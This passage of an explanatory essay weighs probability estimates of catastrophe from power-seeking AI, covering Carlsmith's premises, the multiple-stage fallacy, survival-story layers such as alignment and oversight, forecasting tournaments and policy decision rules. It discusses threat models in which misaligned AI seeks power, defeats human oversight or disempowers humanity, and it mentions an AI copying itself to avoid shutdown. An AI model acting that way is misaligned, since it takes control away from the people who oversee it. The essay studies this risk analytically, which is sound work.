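If there is a 40% chance that a superintelligence would spare us even when this argument fails, the total probability that it spares us is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4, or about 0.47. The argument contributes only 0.11 of this. A critic who finds the argument's weak premise has shown that it gives little support for its conclusion, which could still be true for other reasons. Likewise, a weak premise in an argument for disaster doesn't show that disaster is unlikely.

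### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. These systems don't have to be superintelligent.

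| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
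| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two weakest premises are the third and fifth. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in unintended ways. He was less sure it would be very hard to build one that wouldn't do so in the situations it would actually face, since developers can train strongly against visible power-seeking and limit what the AI can do. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control.

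A premise also deserves attention if its probability is very uncertain. Changing the third premise to 10% lowers the total to 1.3%, and changing it to 80% raises the total to 10.3%. Varying the sixth between 90% and 100% only moves the total between 4.9% and 5.4%. Most readers could therefore learn more by studying training than by studying the philosophical question of whether losing power would be so bad.

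Suppose someone became certain of the first two premises because companies had built such systems and were competing to sell them. The combined probability would be 9.9% if the other numbers stayed the same, but they should probably change too. If the systems arrived decades before 2070, researchers would have had less time to make them safe, though the world might also have more time to respond before then.

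Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put his chance at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that the markets' figure requires something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, numbers that many people would have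 thought overconfident.

The forecaster was wrong to leave Trump's chance at each later stage at 50% even assuming he had passed the earlier ones, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Trump's success alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People split a claim into many stages and give each too low a conditional probability, which makes the claim look improbable. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, lists the three faults Yudkowsky identified. People don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. They also forget that the result could happen without some of the stages. And they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages lowers the final probability. If a claim with a true probability of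 90% is split into twenty equally likely stages, each needs a probability of nearly 99.5%. A forecaster who cautiously gives each stage 95% will end up with 36% for the whole claim.

Harms makes this charge against the blogger who wrote *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave humanity five chances to avoid catastrophe:

- nobody ever builds a superintelligence (10%);
- ordinary training makes it safe (70%);
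- better methods make it safe if ordinary training doesn't (70%);
- people see it misbehave and shut it down in time (60%);
- it can't defeat humanity (20%).

All five stages have to fail, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and answered that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

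An estimate of a conditional probability has to account for what we would learn if the condition were true. If ordinary training had failed, we would know that making an AI safe was harder than the blogger expected, which should lower our confidence in the better methods too. If their chance of success fell from 70% to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. Harms also complains that the list leaves out some routes to disaster, including people gradually losing power. The blogger counted deliberate misuse separately, at 8%.

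Harms's best example is an alarming calculation with the same fault. Suppose you estimate humanity's chance of surviving a hundred years of superintelligence one year at a time. You know nothing special about 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving it feels reasonable. If you do this for every year, you get a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. But people who had lived safely beside a superintelligence for 67 years would have good evidence that it wasn't very dangerous.

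### What Carlsmith did about it

Carlsmith acknowledged all three faults but didn't think they were a reason to stop dividing arguments into premises. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a short argument can hide this. To test whether the number of premises affected his answer, he rewrote the argument with three. He gave 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to their being difficult to make safe, and 20% to the resulting disempowerment and catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He also stated the premises positively, as ways things could turn out well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

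He admitted that this check was limited because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and already knew which answer would be consistent. A better test would give the long version to one group and the short version to another, without showing either group his numbers. If the group with six premises gave a much lower total, the format would be affecting the answer.

Carlsmith also agreed that a catastrophe could happen without all his premises being true. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident even if it didn't look attractive to use. He therefore called 5% a lower bound and suggested adding one or two percentage points. But if his probabilities for the six premises were too high, the true figure could still be below 5%.

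Yudkowsky's example of a particularly bad calculation was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman agreed in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that people could misuse the method. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the opposite bias in a 1974 passage that the website Farnam Street quotes. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, he wrote, because they start from the probability of one step and don't adjust it enough. A machine that needs all of its 2,000 independent parts will fail about 86% of the time if each part is 99.9% reliable, though most people would trust a part that good.

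Both biases can occur in the same debate. Someone who judges the argument as a whole may forget how many steps it has, while someone who multiplies probabilities may have set each one too low. If the two methods give very different answers, it is worth finding out why before choosing one.

### Estimates that rise together

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. Their estimates were positively correlated for thirteen of the fifteen pairs of premises, so reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability than other reviewers did tended to give the other premises higher probabilities too.

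One explanation is that a general outlook influences many of the answers. For example, somebody who expects companies to give in to bad incentives may expect them both to build dangerous AIs and to use them carelessly. If the earlier premises turn out to be true, that is evidence for the outlook of the people who expected them, so a forecaster should then move towards those people's estimates for the later premises.

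Suppose you think two outlooks are equally likely. On the gloomy one, each of five premises has a probability of 0.9, and on the cheerful one each has 0.3, so you give each premise 0.6. The probability that all five are true is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 0.30. Multiplying five 0.6s gives only 0.08, because it ignores how the premises are related. Each premise that turns out to be true makes the gloomy outlook more probable, which raises the probability of the next premise from 0.6 to 0.75, then 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89.

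The correlations in the reviewers' estimates are only weak evidence that anyone made this mistake. The fifteen figures come from the same people, so they aren't fifteen separate pieces of evidence. People with different outlooks would also give correlated estimates even if they had all updated correctly. Still, the correlations are a good reason to redo the calculation separately for each outlook, which could change either optimistic or pessimistic estimates.

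### When one reason is enough

All this assumes that an argument needs every premise. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of a disaster conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions can cause it. A disjunction is at least as probable as its *most* probable condition. If any of five independent routes could lead to a disaster, and each had a probability of 0.3, the probability of the disaster would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

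Many arguments combine both forms. Suppose a disaster happens if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is true, and the three claims are independent, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first route has a probability of 0.2. Adding 0.1 for the second route and subtracting the overlap of 0.02 gives a total of 0.28. The total can exceed C3's probability, the lowest of the three, because the disaster can happen without C3.

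A single premise may also have several independent supports. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), MIRI argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform people. It might have several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and MIRI argues that any one of them would be enough. If so, a critic who refutes only the claim about speed hasn't refuted the premise. But MIRI still has to show that each advantage would be enough by itself, since an AI could be very fast at mathematics and still be slow at running experiments.

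### Soares's list of what has to go right

In Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), survival is the improbable outcome. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like ours. Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes at over 90%, and described what would have to go right for us to avoid it:

- The world has to allow a careful organisation enough time to build a safe AGI, and there has to be a way to use it to prevent others from causing a disaster.
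- Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it.
- The organisation has to tell real solutions from false ones under pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

Each item contains several more requirements. If survival depends on meeting all of them, failing any one means ruin, which is why he calls the ruin scenarios disjunctive.

Soares anticipated the reply that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He said that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Strictly, it can't fall below the chance that humanity is both competent and successful. If there are ten independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance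 of survival is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 95% chance of meeting each one, that possibility alone gives about a 6% chance of survival.

He remained pessimistic because he saw little sign of such competence, citing the American government's handling of COVID-19. That is relevant evidence about how institutions respond to unfamiliar dangers, but one government's mistakes in one crisis aren't enough to predict how every government and company would respond to AI.

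Soares also admitted that some requirements are substitutes, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. The list therefore includes more than has to go right. More importantly, as one commenter pointed out, the list assumes that an early misaligned AGI would defeat us, so it leaves out the possibility that it tries and fails. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with reasons to expect it to win, including how quickly Go programs overtook the best human players. Even if his reasons are good, the premise they support should be included in the calculation.

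### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has only two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then look for ways in which one of the premises could fail:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
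- **Alignment.** Powerful AIs have goals that prevent them from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable AIs that want to destroy us.

The philosophers compare these to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so they multiply together the chances that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have. They consider a period of a few thousand years and count some outcomes short of extinction as destruction, such as people permanently losing the ability to make meaningful choices.

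| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. (Cappelen and colleagues say that it is the chance of *survival* that differs by 6,561 times, but the optimist's is actually only about 2.9 times the pessimist's.)

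The argument for destruction works only if every layer fails, so its weakest premise is that our most reliable layer will fail. If one layer had a 99% chance of saving us after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be at most 1%, however unreliable the other three were. An optimist therefore doesn't need to defend all four stories.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that every layer faces serious difficulties and conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. To show how confident an optimist has to be, they suppose an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us. To keep the total below 5%, alignment and oversight together must save us more than 75% of the time in the remaining cases. This helps locate the disagreement, but someone who has studied training and is optimistic about it might readily accept 75%. The blogger whose estimate came to 2.6% gave the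 two kinds of training a combined 91%.

Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends heavily on the length of the period. People and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and small risks build up over thousands of years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would leave only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years. But this calculation needs the same caution as Harms's hundred-year example, because people who had controlled powerful AIs for five centuries would have reason to think the annual risk was lower than they first feared. Cappelen and colleagues answer in part that developers would keep making a safe system more powerful, so each new version would bring new risks and past success would be less reassuring.

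### Critics of the survival stories

In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. For example, many powerful AIs, including misaligned ones, might prevent one another from taking over, without people overseeing them in any normal sense. Adding an "anything else" category doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains.

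Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound on the chance of destruction, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. For instance, nobody could consistently accept both Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01% if the two calculations defined catastrophe the same way. Like Carlsmith's lower bound, the upper bound is reliable only if the estimates for the individual stories are accurate.

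Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story with many AIs, but they doubt that they have overestimated the danger by much. They compare their list to the usual reasons why a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a better party, which probably cover most of the possibilities. However, we know a great deal about why people miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation meet a superintelligence. A fifth story with a 20% chance of coming true would lower the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 5%, and one with a 50% chance would lower it to about 3.1%.

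Many AIs might not be such a reliable layer. The philosophers suggest that aligned and misaligned AIs might bargain, leaving humanity with a share of the world's resources. The AIs might also fight, and the misaligned ones might be stronger because nobody had reduced their abilities for the sake of safety.

Another critic, Rory Svarc, defended the alignment story by pointing out that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries often have them and survive. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries are partly restrained by the damage their rivals could do to them, and that a vastly more powerful AI might not fear us. Their reply is a reason to lower the probability of the alignment story, but they don't claim it shows that alignment will fail.

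### Which outcome is the default?

Kate Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that people usually start by assuming humanity will survive and ask what might destroy it. Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy us and ask what might save us. That puts pressure on optimists to explain how things will go well, which is fair, since a lack of proof for one outcome is not a reason to assume the other.

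But the starting assumption doesn't determine the arithmetic. In the survival stories, humanity is destroyed only if four things all fail, while in Soares's model it survives only if many things all succeed. Someone with no strong opinion who gives every item 50% will find that survival is likely under the first and unlikely under the second.

| What the forecaster lists | Chance given to each | Chance of disaster |
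|---|---|---|
| Four things that must all go wrong for disaster | 50% | 6.25% |
| Four things that must all go right for survival | 50% | 93.75% |

The answer changes between the first row and the second because the first list rests on the assumption that one success is enough to save us, and the second on the assumption that one failure is enough to ruin us. The forecaster has learned nothing about AI in between. Both assumptions are claims about the world, and they need evidence as much as the probabilities do.

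You can check them by supposing that one item at a time turns out the other way. For example, if people could still shut the AI down after researchers missed one lethal problem, then solving every problem in advance isn't necessary for survival. If a ban on research fails, and a good alignment method wouldn't protect everyone from a company that didn't use it, then alignment alone isn't enough to save us, and the story has to include who else must use the method.

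Estimating the probabilities of disaster and survival separately also helps, because they must add up to 100%. Someone who gets 6.25% for disaster from one list of premises and 6.25% for survival from the other still has 87.5% to account for.

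## Allow for hidden errors, then decide what to do

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises accounts only for the doubts you know about. The argument may also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, such as a missing premise or an arithmetic error. For example, Cappelen and colleagues attached their factor of 6,561 to the wrong quantity. Nothing in their argument depended on it, but other mistakes can change an argument's conclusion.

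### The chance that the argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and it can't include the possibility that the argument itself contains a serious flaw. To get a figure you can act on, you need two more numbers:

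belief = (argument's figure × chance it is sound) + (belief without it × chance it is unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. You should then put the chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

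One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it.

The formula also applies to arguments about a superintelligence. Suppose an alarming argument gives a 95% chance of disaster, and you think it has a 60% chance of being sound. If you would put the chance of disaster at 20% were the argument unsound, your overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 65%. Now suppose a reassuring argument gives a 0.1% chance of disaster and has a 90% chance of being sound. If your estimate would be 10% were it unsound, your overall estimate should be 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times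 the argument's figure.

| Belief in disaster if the argument is unsound | After the alarming argument | After the reassuring argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 61% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 65% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 77% | 5.1% |

With the alarming argument, your estimate can't fall below 57%, because you are 60% sure of an argument that puts the probability at 95%. To go below that, a critic has to show that the argument is less likely to be sound. With the reassuring argument, your estimate depends almost entirely on the first column. Someone who offers a very low figure should therefore spend less time refining it and more time explaining why we would probably be safe even if they had made a mistake.

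You should not count the same doubt twice. Your estimate of the argument's chance of being sound should allow only for flaws you haven't found. If you have already lowered the probability of a premise because it relies on a shaky comparison with evolution, that comparison is not a reason to lower this estimate too.

### Where to look for a flaw

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46, and the error went uncorrected for over thirty years. American weapons designers expected their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. In an argument about a superintelligence, the theory (perhaps that capable agents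 maximise expected utility) and the model (perhaps a single AI facing a united humanity) deserve more suspicion than the calculation.

Long arguments by experts can contain flaws that other experts miss. Before physicists started up a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, near New York, an influential analysis put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis had about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the risk it estimated.

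The accelerator had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the fact that similar collisions happen throughout space and haven't destroyed the Earth. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The argument was flawed, but as far as anyone can tell, its conclusion that the accelerator was safe was still right.

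A second argument helps a great deal if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The safety analysis for a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, gave reasons to think that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. It also argued that if they didn't, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in the physics of evaporation wouldn't affect the evidence from the stars. By contrast, if ten essays all rely on instrumental convergence, or all rely on the good behaviour of present chatbots, an error in that shared premise would undermine all ten.

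Even several good arguments can't justify an arbitrarily extreme probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from a particle collider would cause a disaster. The physics may imply that figure, but nobody should be that sure they got the physics right.

This reasoning also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which might contain a mistake. They reply that this would make surprisingly little difference. Suppose you are 90% sure that they are wrong and that you should accept the report's probability of one in a billion. The remaining 10% still raises your overall probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

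### What you would believe without the argument

The hardest number to choose is the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument fails. You could imagine that a reliable friend tells you the argument has a fatal flaw, but not what it is, and then ask what other evidence you would have about the conclusion.

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, describes two ways of using such evidence. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several perspectives, such as a detailed model, expert opinion and the record of similar predictions, and weights each one by its robustness, meaning roughly how likely it is to hold up after more information and thought.

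He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar. He then cuts the space charity's figure by 95% because it is so speculative, and makes three more large cuts for weak management, expert doubts and a poor track record among such charities. Together, the cuts reduce the figure to 1/8,000 of the original, but it is still higher than the vaccine charity's because the number of future lives was so large. The cluster thinker does the same calculation but gives it no extra weight for producing an enormous answer, and she chooses the vaccine charity.

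Karnofsky believes cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, because one bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten propositions in favour of signing up for cryonics and thought each had a 50–80% chance of being true. If the right figure for just one of them is 1 in 100,000, his overall estimate is far too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk man who has reasoned that he should jump from a height. The man can't safely correct for being drunk by adjusting his estimates, because he would still be drunk when he adjusted them. He would do better to have a firm rule against acting on strange conclusions.

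Karnofsky warns that cluster thinking can make people conform to common beliefs that are badly wrong. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which is better for finding new ideas and for understanding unprecedented situations. The arrival of a superintelligence would be such a situation, so familiar patterns would be less reliable than usual, but so would detailed, untested models.

Some people use cluster thinking as an excuse to ignore an argument they can't answer. Giving an argument little weight doesn't by itself make its conclusion improbable, because the weight has to go to other considerations. A person who sees no flaw in the case for disaster, but gives it little weight, should be able to say which other considerations point towards safety. Changing that person's mind requires different kinds of evidence for the same conclusion, since repeating the original argument more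 carefully won't do much.

### The record of failed prophecies

In a talk criticising fears about superintelligence, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski pointed to the many failed predictions of the end of the world. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon were wrong, and often suffered for it. But many people have also wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who concluded from this that the Wright brothers would fail would have been wrong.

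MIRI's other example is Norman Borlaug, an agronomist who bred more productive wheat. If he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have rejected the prediction because hardly anyone in history could truthfully make it. MIRI distrusts such objections because they work just as well against someone who is right as against a crank. It says that once we have heard a person's arguments, we should judge the arguments and put little weight on whether the person looked like a crank.

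A bad track record can't refute an argument, but it gives us a starting point. If 10,000 people had predicted that they would save a billion lives and one of them did, then 1 in 10,000 would be a sensible first estimate of the chance that a stranger who predicted the same was right. We could then raise that estimate a great deal after examining the wheat he had bred. Examining the details isn't foolproof either. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, knew a lot about aerodynamics, but his aeroplane crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

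The failed prophecies are most useful for judging how much weight to give the fact that many people are now afraid. People have so often wrongly believed the end was near that their fear alone is weak evidence. We can learn less from the failures about AI itself, because few of the earlier prophets worried about anything like a machine that outthinks people. The record also has the same gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found. Nobody could read a historical record that included a correct prediction of human extinction, so the lack of one shouldn't reassure us.

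Confident reassurances about AI also have a poor record. In 2022, superforecasters, people who have been very accurate at predicting events like elections and wars, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025.

### Forecasters who would not move

That forecast comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict risks to humanity. The tournament involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The institute has since asked related questions in two other studies.

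| Study | Event by 2100 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |
| Sceptics and worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Sceptics 0.12%, worried experts 20% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

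The rows aren't directly comparable, because the events and the people differ. The newest figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how capable AI is by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A superintelligence is closer to the rapid scenario, so its 10% figure is more relevant. But the question is about deaths, which an AI can cause without having harmful goals.

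The forecasters in the tournament had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind. Perhaps they didn't try hard enough or didn't understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to rule this out. The researchers gave eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts eight weeks to find the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried expert 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the discussion wasn't what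 changed their forecasts.

They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups agreed about more than you would guess from these numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts 40%. Much of the disagreement was about speed. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried experts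 from how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the results suggested that people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, so their case is bound to be more theoretical. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said a long argument that fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records is probably not good enough to rely on. Both points are reasonable, since predicting an unprecedented event requires some theory and most such theories are wrong.

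The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been resolved by then. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the future was. So far, these results give no good reason to simply adopt either the sceptics' figure or the worried experts' figure.

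Suppose you use each group's figure as the probability you would assign if an argument were unsound. After the alarming argument above, 0.12% gives you a final estimate of 57%, and 20% gives you 65%. After the reassuring one, the same figures give you 0.10% and 2.1%, which differ by a factor of about twenty. So the forecasters' disagreement matters most to people who are inclined to feel safe.

The worried experts had already heard the usual arguments for disaster and believed at least some of them, so their 20% is probably too high an estimate for the case where those arguments are unsound. Likewise, the sceptics' 0.12% is probably too low if the reassuring arguments fail, since it may rest partly on them.

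### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can predict car accidents from earlier ones, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Nobody has past extinctions by AI to count, or a theory good enough to calculate the risk. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

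People who run forecasting tournaments share some of these doubts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback comes slowly and there are no good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* adds that small changes in wording produced very different answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. It also reports that some forecasters have joked about giving extinction a low probability, since no one would be left to score them if they were wrong.

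One reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the risk, because if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk is too low to justify action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned NASA not to launch it in 1986, and it broke apart soon after take-off, killing everyone aboard. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, only their own judgement of limited evidence, but that judgement was still worth listening to because NASA had to decide whether to launch.

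This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a lack of reliable numbers is a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't make the numbers reliable. An estimate that could as easily have been 1% or 20% can't justify a policy that makes sense only at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor acting, through policies that suit a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

It often helps to report a range of probabilities instead of one number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A single estimate of "about 40%" would hide the difference between this die and one you had examined thoroughly. CSET calls lower bounds like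 this 1/6 "Belief" and upper bounds like this 4/6 "Plausibility". It thinks such measures suit AI risk because ignorance is a bigger problem there than randomness.

### Choosing between policies

A decision-maker with a range of estimates still has to choose. Suppose a government can let companies build a superintelligence now or make them wait five years. A disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting means a loss of 20 units because the benefits arrive later, but the extra safety work halves the chance of disaster. These numbers are invented. The table shows the expected loss, which is the chance of disaster times 1,000, plus 20 if the government waits.

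| Policy | Chance of disaster if companies go ahead: 0.1% | 5% | 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 50 | 200 | 80 |
| Wait | 20.5 | 45 | 120 | 19.5 |

Waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above 4%. People who disagree about the chance therefore need to settle whether it is 1% or 10% before choosing, but not whether it is 10% or 50%.

If nobody can say where in the range the true probability lies, the government could choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one for a given probability. Going ahead could turn out 80 units worse than waiting, while waiting could turn out 19.5 units worse than going ahead, so by this rule the government should wait. In their RAND study of long-term policy, Lempert and colleagues similarly recommend looking for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well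 in many plausible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

These rules are only as good as the numbers in the table. If waiting meant a loss of 90 units, it would be worthwhile only above 18%, and its maximum regret would be the larger one (89.5 against 10). The loss could well be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists possible benefits of rapid progress that include ten more years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases we can't yet eradicate.

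The assumption that waiting halves the risk matters just as much. If companies used the five years only to build more powerful systems, the delay would achieve nothing, however likely a disaster was. The delay could increase the risk if it let a less careful country build superintelligence first. People who argue for slowing down often concentrate on the size of the danger and assume that the policy would reduce it.

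A different approach is the precautionary principle, usually understood to mean that governments should not wait for proof before guarding against serious or irreversible harm. This is sensible when protection requires little sacrifice or the alternative is extinction. But a strong version, which forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, is no help when every option might cause one. A ban on superintelligence could lead to disaster if it provoked a war or pushed the research into secret laboratories. The principle is most helpful for deciding who has to provide the evidence. A company that wants to do something irreversible to everybody should have to show that the action is safe enough.

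### When it pays to wait and learn

Waiting is also easier to reverse than going ahead, because a government can end a delay but may not be able to switch off a superintelligence. That is a reason to wait if we would learn something by waiting.

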